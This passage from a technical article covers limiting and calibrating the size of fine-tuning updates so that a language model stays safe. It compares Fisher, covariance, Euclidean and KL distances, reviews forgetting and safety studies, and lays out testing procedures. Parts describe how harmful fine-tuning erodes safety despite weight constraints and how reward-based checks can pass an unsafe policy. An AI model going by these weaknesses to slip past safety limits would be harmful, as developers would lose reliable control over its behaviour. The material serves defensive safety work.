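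Risk here means the probability that an update leaves the policy's true expected reward no higher than the reference policy's. The policy is a vector π of probabilities, one for each prompt-answer pair, and its Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives ∂π/∂θ with respect to the weights θ. The measured rewards R are normally distributed around the true rewards r with covariance Σ. According to the proposition, G = JᵀΣJ minimises the risk among positive-definite metrics on the weights if J has full column rank and the update is small enough.

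The measured reward gradient is JᵀR. Its average is the true gradient Jᵀr and its covariance is JᵀΣJ, so the metric assigns larger distances to movement in directions where reward errors make the gradient less reliable. The true gain from a step G⁻¹JᵀR is rᵀJG⁻¹JᵀR, which is normally distributed. Choosing G = JᵀΣJ maximises the ratio of the gain's mean to its standard deviation and therefore minimises the chance that the gain is negative.

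Suppose the true gradient is (1, 1) and its two components are measured with error variances of 4 and 0.25. The gain from a Euclidean step is proportional to the sum of the measured components, which has mean 2 and standard deviation 2.06, so the risk of a negative gain is 17%. The covariance metric weights the first component by ¼ and the second by 4. This raises the mean to 4.25 and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so the risk falls to 2%.

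#### Comparison with the Fisher matrix

In the same notation, the Fisher matrix is JᵀΠ⁻¹J, where Π is the diagonal matrix of the reference policy's probabilities. Both metrics use J to convert weight changes into probability changes. Fisher distance then counts a change more heavily when the reference policy rarely gives that answer, whereas the covariance metric does so when the answer's reward is uncertain.

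An answer with a probability of 0.001 and a reward variance of 0.01 has a weight of 1,000 in the Fisher metric and 0.01 in the covariance metric. For an answer with a probability of 0.5 and a variance of 5, the weights are 2 and 5. Under the covariance metric, an update could therefore raise the probability of a rare dangerous answer while adding little to the distance, if the reward model assigns that answer a low variance.

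The two metrics are proportional if the variance of each answer's estimated reward is inversely proportional to that answer's probability. This would happen if developers estimated each reward by averaging equally noisy ratings, and collected ratings in proportion to how often the policy gave each answer. A reward model generalises between answers, so its errors may not follow this pattern.

The covariance metric and Fisher distance are zero for the same weight changes, namely those that leave π unchanged to first order. Symmetries also violate the proposition's requirement that J have full column rank, so a developer would need damping here too.

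#### Where the theory stops

The proposition holds only for updates too small to push any answer's probability to zero in the linear approximation. The allowed squared size is proportional to the square of the smallest reference probability. For a 100-token answer with a probability of 0.5 per token, that square is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, far below the smallest positive number that single precision can represent. Useful updates to language models are therefore much too large for the proposition to apply.

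Banerjee and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic choices between 100 answers. With a uniform reference policy, the covariance metric reduced the risk from 19.0% to 6.7%, measured on probabilities instead of network weights. In another experiment, with updates far beyond the allowed size, the covariance metric was still safer on average but was worse than the Euclidean metric in one of 20 cases.

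Their language-model method, RAPO, subtracts a baseline from each reward, divides the result by the estimated reward variance and keeps PPO's usual KL constraint. It does not compute JᵀΣJ. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probability of ending up worse than the reference policy was 4.7% to 7.0%, depending on the size of the trust region, compared with 27.7% to 64.3% for ordinary PPO. The improvement was smaller on Pythia-1.4B, with none at one of the five trust-region sizes. These results support using reward uncertainty, but they don't test the proposed metric on network weights. The "true" reward was itself another reward model. Risk was also measured by overall reward, so a policy could pass while becoming more willing to answer dangerous requests.

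To use the metric, a developer must know Σ, including how errors on different answers are correlated. Banerjee and colleagues estimated only the variances, from the disagreement between reward models. But models trained on the same data can share mistakes that don't show up as disagreement. If each score contains a shared error with variance 4 and an individual error with variance 1, this method gives a variance of 1 instead of 5. A developer can set a higher variance by hand for kinds of dangerous request that the preference data lacks, so that changes to those answers don't get a small distance just because the models agree.

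## Setting the limit and checking it against behaviour

Weighting a distance towards safety determines which changes count most, but not how large an update can get before the policy becomes unsafe. To find that limit, developers have to train some updates, measure their size and test the resulting policies.

### Calibrating on trial updates

1. Train at least 50 trial updates from the reference policy. Vary the training method, the data, the learning rate and the length of training. Some of the updates should make the policy unsafe, since otherwise the trials can't show where the danger starts. If customers will supply training data, include harmful data.
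2. Compute every candidate distance for each update, as well as the true KL divergence.
3. Test each retrained policy on safety prompts that played no part in building any of the metrics.
4. For each distance, compute its rank correlation with the rate of unsafe answers. This compares only the order of the updates, so the units don't matter.
5. For each distance, find the zero-failure radius, which is the largest radius within which every trial update passed.

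In a small example, an update (u₁, u₂) changes a policy's refusal logit to 3 + 10u₁ + u₂. The reference policy gives unsafe answers to 4.7% of dangerous requests, and the developer accepts up to 10%.

| Update | Euclidean distance | Fisher distance | Unsafe answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.01, −0.2) | 0.20 | 0.02 | 5.2% | Pass |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.11 | 2.9% | Pass |
| (0, −0.6) | 0.60 | 0.13 | 8.3% | Pass |
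| (−0.1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.21 | 11.9% | Fail |
| (−0.2, 0.4) | 0.45 | 0.34 | 19.8% | Fail |
| (−0.3, 0) | 0.30 | 0.64 | 50.0% | Fail |

The rank correlation is 0.94 for Fisher distance and −0.26 for Euclidean distance. Fisher distance was certain to do well here because the policy has only one behaviour and the matrix is exact. Its correlation is below 1 because Fisher distance ignores sign. For example, the update (0, 0.5) made the policy safer but has a larger Fisher distance than (0.01, −0.2).

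The zero-failure radius is just under 0.10 for Euclidean distance and just under 0.21 for Fisher distance. These radii can't be compared directly, because multiplying a metric's matrix by 100 makes every distance, and therefore the radius, ten times as large without changing which updates pass. It is fairer to compare how many of the safe updates fit inside each radius. All three fit inside the Fisher radius, and none fits inside the Euclidean one. For a real model, developers should also compare the best new-task score among the updates inside each radius, because a limit could be safe but admit only useless updates.

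This function returns the rank correlation, the smallest failing distance and the share of safe updates below it:

```python
from scipy.stats import spearmanr

def calibrate(distance, unsafe, limit):
    trials = list(zip(distance, unsafe))
    radius = min((d for d, r in trials if r > limit), default=float("inf"))
    safe = [d for d, r in trials if r <= limit]
    room = sum(d < radius for d in safe) / max(len(safe), 1)
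    return spearmanr(distance, unsafe)[0], radius, room
```

An infinite radius means that no trial failed, so the developer needs harsher trials.

Checkpoints from a single run can make any metric look good, because distance and damage both tend to grow as training continues. It is better to compare separate runs, and to leave one training method out when choosing the radius, then test the radius on that method. The comparison also needs enough runs, because a few runs can show a strong correlation by chance. Springer and colleagues compared seven fine-tuning datasets, and with seven points a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level.

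A zero-failure radius is also optimistic, because the developer chose it to exclude the failures in that set of trials. The developer can correct for this by training fresh updates that fall inside the radius and testing them. If 30 fresh updates all pass, the failure rate for updates of that kind could still be as high as 10% (with 95% confidence), and if 300 pass, it could be as high as 1%.

### Which distances predict forgetting?

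The broadest comparison so far is the digits-and-clothing experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues. They trained the network with five methods, collected about 500 results per method, and fitted a quadratic curve relating forgetting to each measure of change.

| Measure of change | Inputs used | Variation in forgetting explained |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, reference to new | New task | 96% |
| KL divergence, new to reference | New task | 93% |
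| Total variation | New task | 80% |
| Fisher-weighted distance | Old task | 58% |
| Spectral norm of the weight change | None | 58% |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | None | 34% |

The Fisher result is surprisingly poor. The Fisher matrix used inputs from the old task, where the forgetting happened, so for small updates the distance should have closely tracked the change in behaviour. The updates may have been too large for the quadratic formula, or the matrix may have been diagonal and missed interactions between weights. A like-for-like test would compute the Fisher distance and the KL divergence on the same inputs. The comparison also omits the other three main candidates: Euclidean, layer-normalised and optimiser-whitened distance.

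A second experiment is better evidence than the correlations. The new task was to tell even digits from odd ones, and the network could answer with any digit of the same parity, so many policies solved it perfectly. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct answers were closest in KL divergence to the old policy and trained the network on those. The network forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning, the best method until then. Such answers may well require smaller weight changes too, so the experiment doesn't completely separate the two explanations.

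*MixSD* (2026) directly tested Euclidean distance on language models. It fine-tuned Qwen3 models of three sizes on new facts and measured forgetting as the drop in their scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Across about 40 checkpoints per size, the correlation between squared Euclidean distance and forgetting was 0.34 for the model with 1.7 billion weights, 0.02 for 4 billion and 0.10 for 8 billion. A Fisher-based ratio correlated more strongly with forgetting, at 0.56, 0.82 and 0.57 respectively.

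That ratio is uᵀFu/‖u‖² divided by the average diagonal entry of F, so it depends only on an update's direction. Shrinking an update to a hundredth of its length leaves the ratio unchanged, although the update then does almost nothing. So the ratio can't be used as a limit, and the correlations don't show how well Fisher distance would have done. The ratio also had an advantage over Euclidean distance, because F came from examples in the same five benchmarks that measured the forgetting.

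*RAFT* (2026) offers mild support for weight distance. Its fine-tuning method moved a three-billion-weight model by 4.6% of its weights' length on average, compared with 5.2% for standard fine-tuning, and the model forgot less. The comparison covers only two methods, so the link between smaller movement and less forgetting could be a coincidence.

#### Contrary results for KL divergence

The KL result has not been replicated consistently. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between KL divergence and forgetting on one dataset, but often a negative one on another. Each correlation used only six models, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level. *Retaining by Doing*, which reported the correlation of 0.52, also notes that a larger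 divergence did not always mean more forgetting. Its estimates used 100 examples.

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) compared two ways of training on rewards. Evolution strategies try random changes to the weights and keep more of those that score well, while GRPO, a policy-gradient method, compares several answers to the same prompt. With evolution strategies, old skills declined as KL divergence grew. GRPO showed no relationship between the two, but its models kept their old skills throughout, so there was hardly any forgetting to predict. This is a good reason to include failures among the trial updates.

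### Evidence on safety

Those studies measured lost skills. For lost safety, the clearest evidence against a Euclidean limit comes from *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026), which trained an aligned model on harmful examples while strictly constraining its Euclidean distance from the original. Between step 60 and step 600, the distance went from 0.90 to 0.88, while the rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 73%. Harmless training moved the weights by more than 2, so in that experiment a Euclidean radius small enough to exclude the harmful model would also have excluded ordinary fine-tuning.

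The KL divergence on the harmful requests cannot also have stayed small. If the model samples its answers, a rise of 65 percentage points requires an average divergence between the two checkpoints of at least 2 × 0.65² ≈ 0.85, by Pinsker's inequality.

Lu and colleagues conclude that constraining weights is the wrong defence, because a large network has so many ways around the constraints. They also tested harmful training that could change the weights only within a random rank-one subspace, and it restored harmful behaviour every time. Their alternative penalises changes in the model's final hidden state (the values from which it computes the next token) on a few dangerous requests. When a tenth of the training data was harmful, an average of 5.7% of answers were harmful with this method, compared with 52.5% for Lisa, which penalises weight distance, and 70.7% for plain fine-tuning. The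 dangerous requests and the test questions came from the same collection, although they did not overlap, so the method may do less well on unfamiliar kinds of request. A developer who controls the training data also faces an easier problem than defending against harmful training.

#### Fisher and Euclidean balls in safe exploration

*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) compared the two metrics in reinforcement learning where an agent should avoid accidents while it is still learning. Before each update, its method looks for a bad policy near the current one by taking a TRPO step in reverse. This step lowers the predicted objective (reward minus a penalty for accidents) as far as possible while keeping half the squared Fisher distance within a limit of δ. The method then computes a new gradient at the bad policy and uses it to update the original weights, which allows for the possibility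 that the current policy is worse than it seems.

Adding this to existing safe-learning algorithms improved safety, performance or both on two navigation and two walking tasks, with five random seeds each. Searching for the bad policy inside a Euclidean ball gave consistently worse results than the Fisher version.

It isn't clear how much of that difference is due to the metric. For the Fisher version, the researchers searched for a good radius δ between 0.00001 and 0.001 and most often settled on 0.0001. Smaller values had almost no effect, and overly large ones made training unstable. The paper reports neither a radius nor a search for the Euclidean version. A fair comparison would tune both radii with the same number of runs.

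The paper's theory doesn't settle the choice between the KL and Euclidean balls either, because the two are identical in the example it analyses. The policy in that example adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1 to a mean action, so the KL divergence is exactly half the squared Euclidean distance. With a ball of radius 0.1, an unsafe action three standard deviations from the mean gets a gradient about 30% larger than usual, and an equally rare safe action gets one about 24% smaller. This helps to explain why the method makes agents cautious.

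### Shrinking an update to fit

If an update u violates the limit uᵀGu ≤ r², the simplest correction is to multiply it by r/√(uᵀGu), which keeps its direction and puts it on the boundary. When distance is also measured with G, the rescaled update is the nearest allowed one to u. By the triangle inequality, every allowed update is at least √(uᵀGu) − r away from u, and the rescaled update is exactly that far away.

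The nearest point depends on the metric. For example, if G is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, and r = 1, the update (0.2, 2) has size √8 ≈ 2.83.

| Correction | Result | Distance moved, using G | Distance moved, Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking along its own direction | (0.071, 0.71) | 1.83 | 1.30 |
| Nearest point in Euclidean distance | (0.002, 1.00) | 2.22 | 1.02 |

Both results satisfy the limit, but they are different policies. Shrinking keeps 35% of each change, while the Euclidean projection keeps 1% of the first change and half of the second. The difference matters when a training method relies on a proof about projection, because the proof usually assumes a particular metric. It also matters when a developer compares two limits, because a difference in performance could come from a change of projection. SafeAdapt's box avoids this problem for diagonal metrics.

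The ball must also be centred on the right point. If the limit applies to the distance from the reference policy, enforcing it means shrinking the whole update θ − θ₀, including what earlier steps contributed. Shrinking only the latest step can't bring the weights back inside the ball if they were already outside it before that step.

### How small steps add up

TRPO and similar methods limit each step's KL divergence from the current policy. With a limit of 0.0001 per step, the final policy's divergence from the starting policy can reach 1 after 100 steps, which is 100 times the sum of the per-step limits.

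For small steps, KL divergence is half the squared Fisher distance, so a step with a divergence of 0.0001 has a length of √0.0002 ≈ 0.014. If 100 such steps all point the same way, their lengths add up to about 1.41, which gives a total divergence of 1. In general, n aligned steps, each with a divergence of k, give a total of n²k. If the steps are perpendicular to each other, their squared lengths add instead, and the total is only nk, or 0.01 here.

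The figure of 1 is exact for a robot whose actions have normally distributed noise of fixed size, if every step shifts the average action the same way. For a policy that refuses with probability 0.999, 100 aligned steps of the same size, none of which would trigger an alarm on its own, lower the probability of refusal to about 0.55. The true KL divergence from the original policy is then 0.60 rather than 1, because the quadratic formula is inaccurate over such a distance.

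Real training steps fall between perfectly aligned and perpendicular. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracked models during harmless fine-tuning and found that they lost safety as their cumulative drift in a dangerous direction grew. Many small steps that lean slightly in the same direction are enough to produce this drift.

A second limit, measured from the fixed reference policy, solves the problem. If the total KL divergence may not exceed 0.01, training can reach the limit in ten aligned steps or 100 perpendicular ones. Similarly, if each release is within 0.01 of the previous one, the tenth can diverge from the first by about 1, so developers should keep measuring from the policy they tested thoroughly. The per-step limit is still useful because it keeps each step small enough for the quadratic formula to be accurate.

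### Testing the final policy

Staying inside a calibrated radius is only a prediction that the policy is safe, so the final policy needs its own tests:

1. Measure the true KL divergence from the reference policy over whole answers, separately for dangerous and ordinary requests. Guo and colleagues define loss of safety in this way, as the average divergence from the aligned model on harmful prompts.
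2. Run the safety tests under deployment conditions.
3. If either result exceeds its limit, halve the update and repeat both measurements.

The KL limit can also come from the calibration trials, since KL divergence was one of the distances measured. A harmless change of wording may exceed this limit, in which case halving the update is unnecessarily cautious. Reading some of the answers will usually show whether the wording is all that changed.

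Shrinking an update can make the policy's behaviour change more. The two-weight policy behaves identically at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), but the halfway point gives a KL divergence of 0.28. Each shrunken update therefore needs the full set of tests, even if the larger one nearly passed.

Repeated testing also raises the chance of accepting an unsafe policy. As in the earlier example, a policy with a true unsafe rate of 11% has about a one in six chance of passing a 10% limit when tested on 1,000 prompts. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of an update, all with this unsafe rate and each on new prompts. Starting with the largest update and accepting the first that passes leads to an unsafe release 84% of the time. Starting with the smallest and stopping at the first failure reduces this to 17%. If only the halving procedure is practical, the accepted version should pass one more test on prompts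 not used in any earlier test.

#### A guarantee for the chosen limit

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) turns the cautious search order into a method with a guarantee. The method leaves the new policy's weights unchanged, caps its probabilities at β times those of the reference policy, and rescales them to sum to one. If the reference policy complies with a dangerous request with probability 0.001 and the new policy with probability 0.5, setting β = 10 reduces the 0.5 to 0.01, and rescaling then raises it to about 0.02.

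The method increases β step by step. At each value, it estimates the new policy's risk by reweighting recorded answers from the safe policy, adds a margin for the next, unseen case, and stops when the estimate exceeds the accepted risk α. If losses lie between 0 and B, the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) ε,

where ε measures how much the chosen β would change, in relative terms, if one calibration example were replaced. For α = 0.01, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.0199, about twice the accepted risk.

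In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a simulated molecular-design task. Without the cap, over 80% of its proposals soon violated the task's constraint. The cap controlled the violation rate, and moderate settings slightly improved the best designs, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

The guarantee covers only average risk. It requires a reference policy whose true risk is already at most α, and it assumes exact weights for the recorded answers, which the experiments had to approximate. The proof extends to other ways of limiting a policy if the policy's probabilities change smoothly enough with the limit. Prinster and colleagues prove that the cap on probabilities meets this condition. Nobody has proved that shrinking a network's weights does, so the search order is still good practice in that case but carries no guarantee.

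### What to publish

A radius can be used only by someone who can reproduce the distance, and it can go out of date when the reference policy changes. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) points out that a safety threshold calibrated on one control policy is not directly valid for the next, because the new policy produces different trajectories. The paper adds a margin for the largest difference between the two. Without such a bound, the radius has to be recalibrated for each new reference policy.

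The example entries below are for a language model, with invented numbers.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Metric | Half the squared Fisher distance, with the matrix taken at the reference weights and summed over each answer's tokens |
| Coordinates | Raw weights in 32-bit precision, with adapters merged and normalisation gains left separate |
| Reference | Checksum of the approved weights and the date of approval |
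| State distribution | 2,000 dangerous requests in six languages and 2,000 harmless requests that resemble them, with the deployed system prompt and temperature |
| Estimator | Four answers per request, sampled from the reference policy, with every token's probability included; code version and random seed |
| Damping | None when measuring; 0.0001 times the identity when choosing a step |
| Radius | 0.01 from the reference and 0.0001 per step; smallest failing trial at 0.014; 80 trial updates from four training methods, then 30 fresh ones inside the radius, all of which passed |
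| Tests | KL divergence in both directions for each kind of request; no unsafe answers to 300 new dangerous requests; the judge's name and version; every shrunken version tested, including the failures |
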